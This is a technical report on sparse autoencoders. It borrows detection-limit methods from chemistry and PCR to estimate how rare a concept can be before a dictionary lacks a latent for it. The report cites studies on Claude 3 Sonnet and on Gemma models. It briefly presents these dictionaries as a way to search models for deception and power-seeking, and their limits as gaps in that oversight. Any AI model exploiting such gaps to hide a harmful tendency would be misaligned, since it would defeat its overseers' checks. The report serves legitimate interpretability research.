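# Detection limits of sparse dictionaries: how rare a concept or behaviour can be before the dictionary misses it

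## What a sparse dictionary is, and what a detection limit is

A sparse dictionary is a tool for reading the internal state of a neural network. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and the dictionary breaks each list into a few recurring parts that people can often name, such as a city, a programming error or a sarcastic tone. The most common kind of sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to extract millions of these parts from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. Some of the parts related to deception, power-seeking and security holes in code.

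Safety researchers would like to search a model in this way for rare and harmful tendencies. If a search finds nothing, the model may have no such tendency, or the dictionary may lack a part for it. Analytical laboratories face the same ambiguity when a test for a drug or a virus comes back negative, so they measure the smallest amount that the test reliably detects, which they call the limit of detection. The equivalent for a dictionary would be the lowest frequency at which a concept can occur in text and still reliably get a part of its own.

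### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. The dictionaries described below work on the residual stream, the vector that each layer takes as input and adds its output to.

Templeton and colleagues started from two hypotheses about these vectors. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. If a token's vector points partly along the direction for San Francisco, San Francisco is part of what the model is representing at that token, and the distance along the direction is how strongly the model represents it. The second, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than its activations have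 dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts represented by these directions interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference stays small as long as only a few of them are present on any one token.

Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as a hypothesised cause of polysemanticity, the tendency of one neuron to respond in several unrelated contexts. If concepts lie along directions that each involve many neurons, we need to find those directions instead of examining neurons one at a time.

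Here, a *feature* is a direction that the model itself uses to represent a concept. Nobody has a complete list of a real language model's features. Researchers know the features for certain only in synthetic data, where they chose them. Many papers, including Templeton's, also call the units of a dictionary "features". This report uses *latent* for those units, because a unit may not match any feature of the model.

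### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a two-layer network that learns to copy its input while using very few of its units at a time. Its first layer, the encoder, takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes one number for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either silent or active to some positive degree. The other layer, the decoder, rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the active latents, each in proportion to its activation value, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$:

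$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts the numbers in both layers so as to minimise a loss, averaged over a large sample of tokens. Templeton and colleagues used this one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2 \Big]$$

The squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction error. The sum after it is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation value and lengthening every direction to match.

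Because the loss is averaged over tokens, a latent for a concept that occurs on one token in ten million can lower the loss by only one ten-millionth of the improvement it makes on that token. The training objective therefore only weakly favours learning such a latent. Consistent with this, Templeton and colleagues report an apparent link between a concept's frequency and the dictionary size needed to find a latent for it.

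A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the latents are the model's own features. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the learned directions "candidate feature directions" and warns against treating an SAE as revealing "the" unique set of features. The reconstruction is also incomplete. Templeton's dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% was left unexplained.

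The number of latents in a dictionary is its *width*. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. Most public dictionaries are far narrower. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, Google's set of dictionaries for its open Gemma 3 models, at widths of about 16,000 and 262,000. It also uses Llama Scope, a set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, at widths of 32,000 and 128,000. Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary is about 130 times as wide as the larger Gemma one.

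The *active budget* is the number of latents that may be active on one token. In Templeton's dictionaries, the average number active was below 300, which for the widest dictionary is fewer than one latent in 100,000. With the loss above, researchers can control the budget only indirectly, by trying values of $\lambda$ and measuring the average number of active latents, which papers report as $L_0$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set it directly in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK variant keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero. This makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary, so the loss reduces to the reconstruction error $\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2$. The penalty also pulls every positive activation towards zero, even where a larger value would reconstruct the vector better, and dropping it removes this side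 effect.

Some latents stop firing during training and never recover, so a dictionary's width overstates the number of latents it can use. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as *dead* if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and as *alive* otherwise. Gao and colleagues adopted the same threshold. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest dictionary, which they trained on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4.

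| Dictionary | Width | Dead | Alive (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, smallest | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| Templeton and colleagues, middle | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues, largest | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |
| Gao and colleagues, largest | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

So the dictionary with 16 million latents had more alive latents than the one with 34 million. Comparisons of size should count only alive latents where a paper reports that number.

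A working latent for a rare concept can be labelled "dead" because the concept is missing from the token sample. If a concept occurs once in 100 million tokens, a sample of 10 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not containing it, so a latent for it would most likely count as dead. Any count of alive latents should therefore be reported with the size of the token sample.

### Limits of blank, detection and quantitation

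In chemistry, a detection limit is how much of a substance (the analyte) a sample must contain before an instrument can distinguish it from a sample with none. An instrument gives a reading even when the sample contains no analyte, and its readings vary from run to run. The readings for a sample with very little analyte therefore overlap with the readings for a sample with none.

Clinical laboratories follow a guideline known as EP17, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, set out its formulas:

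$$\text{limit of blank} = \text{mean}_{\text{blank}} + 1.645 \times \text{SD}_{\text{blank}}$$

$$\text{limit of detection} = \text{limit of blank} + 1.645 \times \text{SD}_{\text{low sample}}$$

SD is the standard deviation of repeated readings. The blank contains no analyte, and the low sample contains a small, known amount. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The 1.645 in the limit of blank therefore sets the false positive rate, so that 5% of blanks give a reading above that limit. The 1.645 in the limit of detection sets the false negative rate, so that a sample with a concentration exactly at the limit of detection gives a reading below the limit of blank 5% of the time.

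Suppose a laboratory tests water for lead. Its blanks average 1.0 microgram per litre with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the limit of blank is 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 1.82. Repeated readings of a sample containing a little lead have a standard deviation of 0.6, so the limit of detection is 1.82 + 1.645 × 0.6 = 2.81. A reading of 2.3 from a customer's tap would be evidence of lead, because few blanks read that high. But water that contained 2.3 micrograms per litre would give a reading below the limit of blank about one time in five, so the laboratory could not reliably detect it.

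The limit of quantitation is the lowest concentration that the laboratory can measure with a stated accuracy. A common requirement is that the standard deviation be no more than 20% of the mean. If the standard deviation in the lead example stays at 0.6, the limit of quantitation is 0.6 / 0.20 = 3.0 micrograms. The limit of quantitation is always at least as high as the limit of detection.

Real assays look much the same. In *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool*, Akinaga, Takahashi and colleagues (2024) measured a molecule from the cell wall of the tuberculosis bacterium in sputum. From 120 blank readings with a mean of 1.35 picograms per millilitre and a standard deviation of 1.02, they calculated a limit of blank of 3.03. From another 120 readings of low-concentration samples, with a standard deviation of 2.21, they calculated a limit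 of detection of 6.67. The limit of quantitation was 7.44.

An older convention used only blanks and set the limit at their mean plus three standard deviations. *A statistical overview of standard (IUPAC and ACS) and new procedures* (Mocak, Bond and colleagues, 1997) shows that only 0.135% of blanks exceed such a limit, but a sample whose true signal lies exactly on it falls below it half the time. Armbruster and Pry quote two toxicologists who objected that the method "defines only the ability to measure nothing". Showing that a method can detect something requires samples that contain a known amount of it. The same objection would apply to a dictionary search tested only on concepts nobody could verify.

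### Detection limits for yes/no tests

Many tests give a yes or no instead of a reading that could be averaged. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), for example, copies a chosen stretch of DNA repeatedly until there is enough to detect. If there is very little DNA to begin with, the reaction either produces a detectable amount or fails. Kralik and Ricchi (2017), in *A Basic Guide to Real Time PCR in Microbial Diagnostics*, argue that the definitions used in chemistry suit such tests badly, because a blank should never test positive and so blanks give no spread of readings from which to calculate a limit. For PCR, the detection limit is usually defined as the amount of DNA that the test detects in 95% of replicates. ISO's *Reproducibility of the level of detection (LOD) of binary methods* also treats yes/no methods as needing their own approach.

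Finding that amount requires testing a series of dilutions. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a fast quantitative real-time PCR assay*, did this for the virus that causes African swine fever. They diluted synthetic viral DNA to five known concentrations, added pig DNA to mimic a clinical sample, and ran 96 reactions at each concentration. A reaction counted as positive if the signal appeared within 40 copying cycles. They also ran 48 reactions without viral DNA.

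| Copies of viral DNA per reaction | Reactions | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 0% |
| 1 | 96 | 44.8% |
| 3 | 96 | 77.1% |
| 5 | 96 | 92.7% |
| 10 | 96 | 97.9% |
| 100 | 96 | 100% |

In these figures, detection becomes steadily more likely as concentration rises, with no sharp cutoff, partly because of chance. When a liquid holds an average of three copies per reaction, some reactions receive more and some receive none. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, the share with none is $e^{-3}$, or 5%. Even a flawless PCR would therefore miss 5% of reactions at three copies, which Kralik and Ricchi give as the theoretical lower limit of the method. The swine fever assay missed 22.9% at that concentration, so chemistry also accounted for some of the misses.

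None of the concentrations gave a hit rate of exactly 95%, but the concentration that would do so lies between five and ten copies. Hwang and colleagues estimated it by probit regression, which converts each hit rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve (0 for 50%, 1.645 for 95%) and fits a straight line to the converted values, usually against the logarithm of the concentration. Their line reached 95% at 6.91 copies, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.40 to 9.85. The 50% point is slightly above one copy, which is consistent with the 44.8% in the table.

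The interval is wide for an experiment with hundreds of reactions because hit rates of 0% and 100% add little or nothing to the fit, which depends mainly on the concentrations in between. Westgard's *Basic Method Validation* adds that the 95% point is less certain than the 50% point because it lies further from the middle of the data. A fitted limit can also be too low. *A qPCR assay for the detection of Phytophthora abietivora* reports a fitted 95% limit of 6.16 copies, but only 15 of 20 new reactions at that concentration (75%) were positive. If the true rate were 95%, a result that low would occur about three times in a thousand. The rate reached 95% at ten copies.

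Kralik and Ricchi also caution that a positive result from a sample below the limit is still valid, because the limit marks where detection stops being reliable, and weaker samples are sometimes detected. They add that the limit applies to the whole procedure, including DNA extraction. Extraction from food or faeces typically recovers 30% of the DNA or less, so a limit measured on purified DNA makes the method look more sensitive than it is in use.

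### Applying the yes/no version to a dictionary

A trained dictionary either has a latent for a given concept or lacks one. Latents produce graded activation values, but the result of a search depends on whether a suitable latent exists. The 95% definition therefore applies almost unchanged.

| In the laboratory | For a dictionary |
|---|---|
| Analyte | Concept |
| Concentration | Concept frequency: occurrences per token in a stated body of text |
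| Instrument | Trained dictionary of a given width and active budget |
| Positive reaction | A latent that satisfies a rule fixed beforehand |
| Replicates at one concentration | Different concepts of about the same frequency |
| Hit rate | Share of those concepts for which the dictionary has a latent |
| Limit of detection | The 95% point: the concept frequency at which the hit rate reaches 95% |

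Concept frequency is a property of the text. It differs from a latent's *firing rate*, the share of tokens on which the latent is active, because a latent can fire on unrelated text or fail to fire where its concept is present.

The two columns match least well on replicates. Hwang's 96 reactions at three copies repeated the same test. Searching one dictionary twice for the same concept gives the same answer, so the replicates have to be different concepts, and concepts of equal frequency can differ in how easily a dictionary learns them. The assay's detection rate similarly varied between genetic groups of the virus. At ten copies, it detected at least 97.9% of the samples in five of the seven groups and 89.6% in the other two. For dictionaries, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found in controlled experiments that whether an SAE recovered a feature depended on the dictionary's width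 and a measure of the feature's strength, as well as its frequency. A dictionary's detection limit is therefore an average over the kind of concept tested, and a limit measured on, say, place names may not hold for deception.

Concept frequency also matters at a different stage from sample concentration. A PCR kit is complete before any sample arrives, so the concentration affects only the test itself. A dictionary learns its latents from its training text, so the relevant frequency is how often the concept appears in that text. Showing the concept to a finished dictionary a thousand times will not add a missing latent. EP17 addresses variation between instruments by requiring manufacturers to establish their limits on at least two instruments and two lots of reagents. The equivalent here is to train the dictionary more than once, from different random starting points.

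As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a detection-limit protocol for sparse dictionaries, so the procedure below is adapted from laboratory practice and is not an established standard. Some recent papers contain parts of such a protocol. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses synthetic data with 16,384 known features and reports a single recovery score for the rarest quarter of them, but a detection limit requires hit rates at a series of frequencies. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether language models can report interventions on their own activations, accepts a null result only after two checks. A simple classifier must find a trace of the intervention in the activations, and the full test must detect the signal from a model trained to report that trace.

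The blank needs more attention for dictionaries than for PCR. A PCR reaction without viral DNA should stay negative, but in a dictionary with a million latents, any one of them could resemble the target by accident, and this becomes more likely as the dictionary grows. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of dictionaries for image models, scores how well latents match labelled concepts such as the colour of a bird's underparts. It subtracts the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size, because untrained dictionaries also score higher as they get larger.

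## Deciding what counts as a hit, a miss and a chance match

Measuring a dictionary's hit rate requires a rule for when a latent belongs to a concept, just as the swine fever assay needed its cutoff of 40 copying cycles. Researchers use several rules, and the same dictionary can have a low detection limit under one and a high limit under another. The rule also has to exclude latents that match the concept by chance, and a wide dictionary contains many of those.

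### Three ways to miss a concept

Sometimes the dictionary has no latent for the concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* describes a likely case, purple underparts in birds. Very few of its labelled photographs show them, and none of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched latents did. The paper attributes this to a lack of training examples.

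A latent may also exist but not fire on the test input. For example, a latent for insider trading might fire on newspaper reports of a trial but not on a message in which a trader hints at a tip.

The searcher may also fail to recognise a latent that exists and fires. In the same study of image models, the latent that best matched the label "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its top images, one of them with no visible ball. Someone labelling the latent from those images would probably write "tennis", and a later search of the labels for balls would miss it.

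Each of these failures needs its own test. Counting hits at several concept frequencies shows how often latents are missing, and synthetic data with known features can confirm the count. Paraphrase tests, in which researchers reword a text and check whether a latent still fires, reveal silent latents. To test recognition, researchers train a behaviour into a model and have someone search for it, because they then know what the searcher should find.

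A search succeeds only if the latent exists, fires on the input and is recognised by the searcher, so the three probabilities multiply. Suppose a concept lies at a dictionary's 95% point, its latent fires on 80% of relevant inputs, and a searcher recognises 90% of such latents. The chance of finding the concept from one relevant input is then 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 68%.

A concept should also count as a miss only if the model represents it. Otherwise, a concept that the model never learned would count against the dictionary. The image study checked whether the model represented each concept by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the full activation vector and learns from labelled examples. The probes scored well above every dictionary, so the activations held information that the latents did not isolate.

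### Rules for a hit

| Rule | What counts as a hit | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An explanation of a latent's top-firing texts names the concept | A person or language model to write explanations |
| One latent | One latent separates texts with the concept from texts without it, above a set score | Labelled texts |
| Small group | A few latents do so jointly | Labelled texts, usually more of them |
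| Direction | A latent's direction lies within a set angle of the concept's direction | A known direction |

The explanation rule is the easiest to apply to a million latents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a common automated version. For each of 200 randomly chosen latents, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts on which the latent fired most strongly and asked for a short description. A second GPT-4o-mini received the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the latent, and guessed which ones did. The score is the share of correct guesses.

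A safety search starts from a concept and looks for latents that detect it, which is the reverse of this procedure. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, show that the two directions can give different results. In their example, three latents fire on tigers, but one also fires on cars, so "tiger" would be a poor explanation of that latent. Explanations also provide little information about the texts on which a latent doesn't fire. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a latent's description fitted the text on which it fired, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 ("cleanly identifies the activating text"). A latent could score 3 every time it fired and still not fire on most texts that contain the concept.

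The one-latent rule can count both kinds of error. Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. The $F_1$ score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Some tests measure plain accuracy on a set in which half the texts contain the concept, which is misleading for rare concepts. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of texts about ghost orchids, a rare flower, and on 1% of all other texts. Its accuracy on the balanced set is 94.5%. But if only one text in 100,000 is about ghost orchids, only about one in 1,100 of the texts it fires on in ordinary use will be about them.

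The small-group rule allows for feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. The image study picks the latent that best matches the labelled examples, sets aside the examples that latent covers, and picks another for the rest. It stops when $F_1$ no longer improves or, in its main tests, once it has picked three latents.

The direction rule is the least likely to produce chance matches. It usually measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of 73,728 random directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given direction is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly, which real activations are not, but the margin is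 very large. The rule does need a known direction to compare against, and only synthetic data provides one with certainty. It also compares only the decoder's direction, so a latent can pass even if its encoder never makes it fire at the right time.

### One dictionary, several limits

Suppose 100 of 10,000 test texts are about ghost orchids. One latent fires on 60 of the 100 and on 20 unrelated texts, for an $F_1$ of 0.67. Another fires on 35 of the remaining 40 and on 5 more unrelated texts. Counting a text as a match when either latent fires gives an $F_1$ of 0.86. With a threshold of 0.8, the concept is a miss under the one-latent rule and a hit under the small-group rule. It would probably also be a hit under the explanation rule if the texts that activate the first latent most strongly are all about ghost orchids.

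Differences like this change the detection limit. If 96% of concepts that occur once per million tokens pass the small-group rule and 80% pass the one-latent rule, the frequency at which 95% pass is below one per million under the small-group rule and above it under the one-latent rule.

Measured scores differ by similar amounts. One of Korznikov's fully trained dictionaries had an average accuracy of 0.72 when a classifier could use one latent per concept and 0.85 when it could use five. The way the latents are chosen also affects the score. In the image study, a dictionary of 2,048 latents scored 0.40 with up to ten latents selected one after another, as described above, but 0.16 with the ten that had the best individual scores.

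A change to the dictionary can look important under one rule and irrelevant under another. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) switched the encoder's scoring to cosine similarity, so that the length of the activation vector no longer counted. Accuracy with one latent rose from 0.667 to about 0.81, but explanation scores stayed between 19% and 21%. A reported detection limit should therefore include the rule used, with its threshold, the largest group of latents permitted and the mix of texts in the test.

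### Concepts represented by a combination

One objection to counting latents is that a concept may not need its own latent. If a dictionary has a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state, the two firing together pick out New York City. The dictionary can then rebuild the part of the model's activation that represents the city, even though no latent is labelled "New York City".

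Combining latents greatly increases the number of concepts a dictionary could represent, since a million latents form about 500 billion pairs. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound of this type but also find a geometric limit. With a ReLU encoder, if a group of latents all fire on two activation vectors, they also all fire on every vector directly between them. So if the vector for a text about Boston lies between the vectors for two texts about New York City, no group of latents can all fire on both New York texts without also all firing on the Boston text. These results describe what suitable latents could represent, but they don't show that training finds such latents.

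The objection is correct that a missing latent does not show that the model lacks the concept or that the dictionary discarded the information. Someone with labelled examples can also recover the combination by training a classifier on several latents.

It is little help to a searcher who reads labels one latent at a time, because neither label mentions New York City and nobody can read 500 billion pairs. The combination may also be less specific than a dedicated latent would be, because Buffalo is another large non-capital city in New York state. A group rule must specify how latents combine. In the image study, a concept counts as present if any latent in the group fires, which suits a concept split into parts. The same rule would count Chicago and Albany as New York City.

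Korznikov and colleagues say that the main uses of SAEs depend on single latents, since researchers label, steer and intervene on them individually. The practical way to report a detection limit is to give two figures, one for single latents and one for groups of latents up to a stated size. The first applies when researchers search through the latents' labels, and the second when they search with labelled examples.

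### Why chance matches grow with width

Suppose a dictionary has $N$ latents and each fires on a share $p$ of texts, independently of the others. The expected number that fire on all of $n$ positive examples by luck is

$$N p^n$$

With a million latents and $p$ = 1%, the expected number of chance matches is about 100 for two positive examples and about 0.01 for four. The 1% is a plausible order of magnitude. In Templeton's smallest dictionary, fewer than 300 of about a million latents are active on an average token, so an average latent would be active in at most 3% of 100-token texts.

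| Positive examples | 1 million latents | 34 million latents | Pairs from 1 million latents, either may fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 3,400 | 200 million |
| 3 | 1 | 34 | 3.9 million |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 78,000 |
| 8 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.01 |

The number of accidental matches rises in proportion to dictionary width, but each extra positive example divides it by 100. Allowing pairs of latents increases it much more, so pairs need eight positive examples to reach the level that single latents reach with four. A looser rule therefore finds more real concepts but needs more positive examples to rule out chance, and rare concepts have few of them.

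Negative examples are less effective at ruling out accidental matches when latents fire rarely. A latent that fires on 1% of texts has a 37% chance of not firing on any of 100 random negative texts, so those texts rule out fewer than two-thirds of the accidental matches from such latents.

Real latents are correlated, so the formula gives far too low a number of chance matches. Suppose all four texts about ghost orchids come from botanical journals, and the dictionary has 200 latents for plants, Latin names and scientific prose that each fire on half of such texts. On average, 12.5 of them will fire on all four, compared with the 0.01 calculated above. Ten negative examples from the same journals would bring the number back to about 0.01, because a latent that fires on half of such texts has roughly a one in a thousand chance of firing on none of the ten. Random web pages would exclude far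 fewer of these latents.

Nobody knows the correlations among a million latents well enough to calculate the true number of chance matches, so it has to be measured with a blank, a control run in which any match should be due to chance. The closest equivalent to a PCR reaction without viral DNA would be to run the whole search on a made-up concept, meaning a random group of texts of the same kind and number as the real positives. Most published blanks instead keep the real concepts and replace the dictionary.

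### Blanks from untrained dictionaries

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* used two collections of photographs, one labelled with 312 attributes of birds and the other with 80 kinds of everyday object. The researchers trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary as a blank, and this score rose steadily with the number of latents for both collections and both image models.

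Even so, trained dictionaries scored clearly higher than untrained ones. The gap was wider in a test that used pairs of edited photographs differing in a single labelled concept, such as a spotted breast instead of a plain one, and measured whether the matched latents switched on or off with the edit. Untrained dictionaries scored close to zero, so few chance matches pass this test. It also exposed matches that subtraction had not removed. As one type of dictionary grew, its matches to the bird labels kept improving over most of the range, but its response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the additional matches were therefore probably to things that only accompany the labelled attribute.

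Trained dictionaries also beat random ones on text. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, used half of the trials to choose the best latent for each trial attribute. It scored those latents on the other half, because the best of many candidates always looks better on the data used to choose it. Random directions reached an $F_1$ of 0.22, and the trained dictionary scored 0.18 higher (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.22). But the trained dictionary was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the random one at predicting whether trials would be completed, and the confidence interval for that difference included zero.

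*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matched terms across vocabularies, using a random dictionary of 131,072 latents as the blank. Under a rule fixed beforehand, the claim in the title would stand only if the trained dictionary did significantly better than the random one in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. On the biomedical tasks, the trained dictionary led by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The random dictionary matched the trained one imperfectly: it averaged 123 active latents against 128, but its median was only 50, and 11% of its latents never fired on the sample used to set its threshold.

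Subtracting an average blank corrects a score, but deciding whether a result is a hit also requires the spread of the blanks. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) comes closest to the laboratory's limit of blank. It looked for latents related to behaviours trained into small Gemma models, and set its noise floor at the 95th percentile. Only one of twelve model variants exceeded the floor, scoring 0.062 against 0.057. If all twelve had been blanks, and assuming independence, the chance of at least one exceeding a 5% threshold would have been 46%, so this result is weak evidence of detection. The paper limits its conclusion to one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, an existing set of labels, and models with a billion parameters.

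### Blanks from frozen-random dictionaries

An untrained dictionary is a weak baseline. Korznikov and colleagues built stronger ones by keeping part of a dictionary at or near random values and training the rest. In the frozen decoder baseline, the decoder directions stay random and the encoder is trained. In the frozen encoder baseline, the encoder's input weights stay random while training sets the thresholds and the decoder, so chance largely determines which texts activate each latent. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the decoder directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

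The main experiments used dictionaries with 73,728 latents, trained on 500 million tokens of text at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The best frozen version scored close to the fully trained dictionary on interpretability, measured by automated explanation score (0.87 against 0.90), on sparse probing with one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes one fact and leaves others alone. For instance, after an edit that moves Paris to Japan, the model should still output that Parisians speak French.

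The table gives the results for one type of SAE, with about 160 latents active per token.

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

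As of October 2026, no published reply appears to address these baselines directly, but the paper's own results provide much of a reply. The headline figures come from different frozen versions. The frozen decoder does well on probing and badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across models and layers, the fully trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, although each comparison had only three training runs per version.

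The frozen versions also learn a good deal. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with almost any feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. The soft-frozen decoder is thus closer to a constrained dictionary than to an untrained one. This answers only part of the criticism, because scores stayed fairly high even under a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3. Editing fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, still not far below the trained scores.

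Another reply is that the metrics are too coarse. The probing tasks cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics, which are all common and broad, so many directions will correlate with them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits the metrics of SAEBench, the suite behind the probing scores, for validity and for noise between runs. Korznikov and colleagues might agree, since they describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

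The case against explanation scores is stronger because it does not depend on frozen dictionaries. Heap et al., in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the explanation scores were similar to those for trained models. One likely reason is that a latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe, whatever the model has learned. This cannot fully explain the frozen dictionaries' scores, since some of their best latents had descriptions such as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines".

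*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high explanation scores on a random GPT-2 model, but the latents did not reappear when the dictionary was retrained from a different random start. Requiring latents to reappear is therefore a useful extra condition for a hit. A stricter measurement of the detection limit would choose latents on one half of a set of labelled examples, score them on the other half, and count a hit only if the score exceeds those from 95% of comparable searches in frozen-random dictionaries.

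## Measuring how the hit rate depends on concept frequency

Only one published study, part of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, appears to have measured a hit rate against concept frequency in a language model. Templeton and colleagues compared their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They give a simple rule for the 50% point, the frequency at which half of the concepts have a latent, but no figure for the 95% point, which is the detection limit.

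### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They preferred concepts with a one-word name that has few other common meanings, and they wanted a wide range of frequencies.

Their hit rule was a version of the explanation rule. They gave the model a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and kept the five latents with the highest activation values on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained what each one responds to, and a person judged whether an explanation specifically named the concept, or a subset of it, as the most important part. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists would not count as a hit for Feynman, but it would barely count if it added "especially Feynman".

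To estimate frequency, they searched a stand-in for the dictionaries' training text for each name with a space on either side.

The hit rate rose with frequency in all four categories (elements, cities, animals and foods). Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, and elements that are rare or absent did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and latents began to appear at a similar frequency in each category. The hit rate followed an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) when plotted against the logarithm of frequency, much as the swine fever assay's hit rate rose with the number of DNA copies.

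Templeton and colleagues also checked the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. About 13 boroughs therefore had no latent that passed the rule.

### One over the number of alive latents

For each dictionary, the 50% point was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents:

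$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

The earlier counts of alive latents then give approximate 50% points.

| Width | Alive | 50% point under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million tokens |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest, but the concept frequency at which its hit rate reaches 50% is only about 11 times lower. Most of the shortfall arises between the middle and largest dictionaries, where width grew eightfold but the number of alive latents grew 4.3-fold.

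To account for differences in dictionary size, Templeton and colleagues also rescaled the frequency axis of each curve by the number of alive latents, so that a value of 1 meant one occurrence per $N_{\text{alive}}$ tokens. The three curves then approximately overlapped. If this holds in general, researchers can use a single curve to estimate the hit rate at any frequency for a dictionary of any size, given its number of alive latents.

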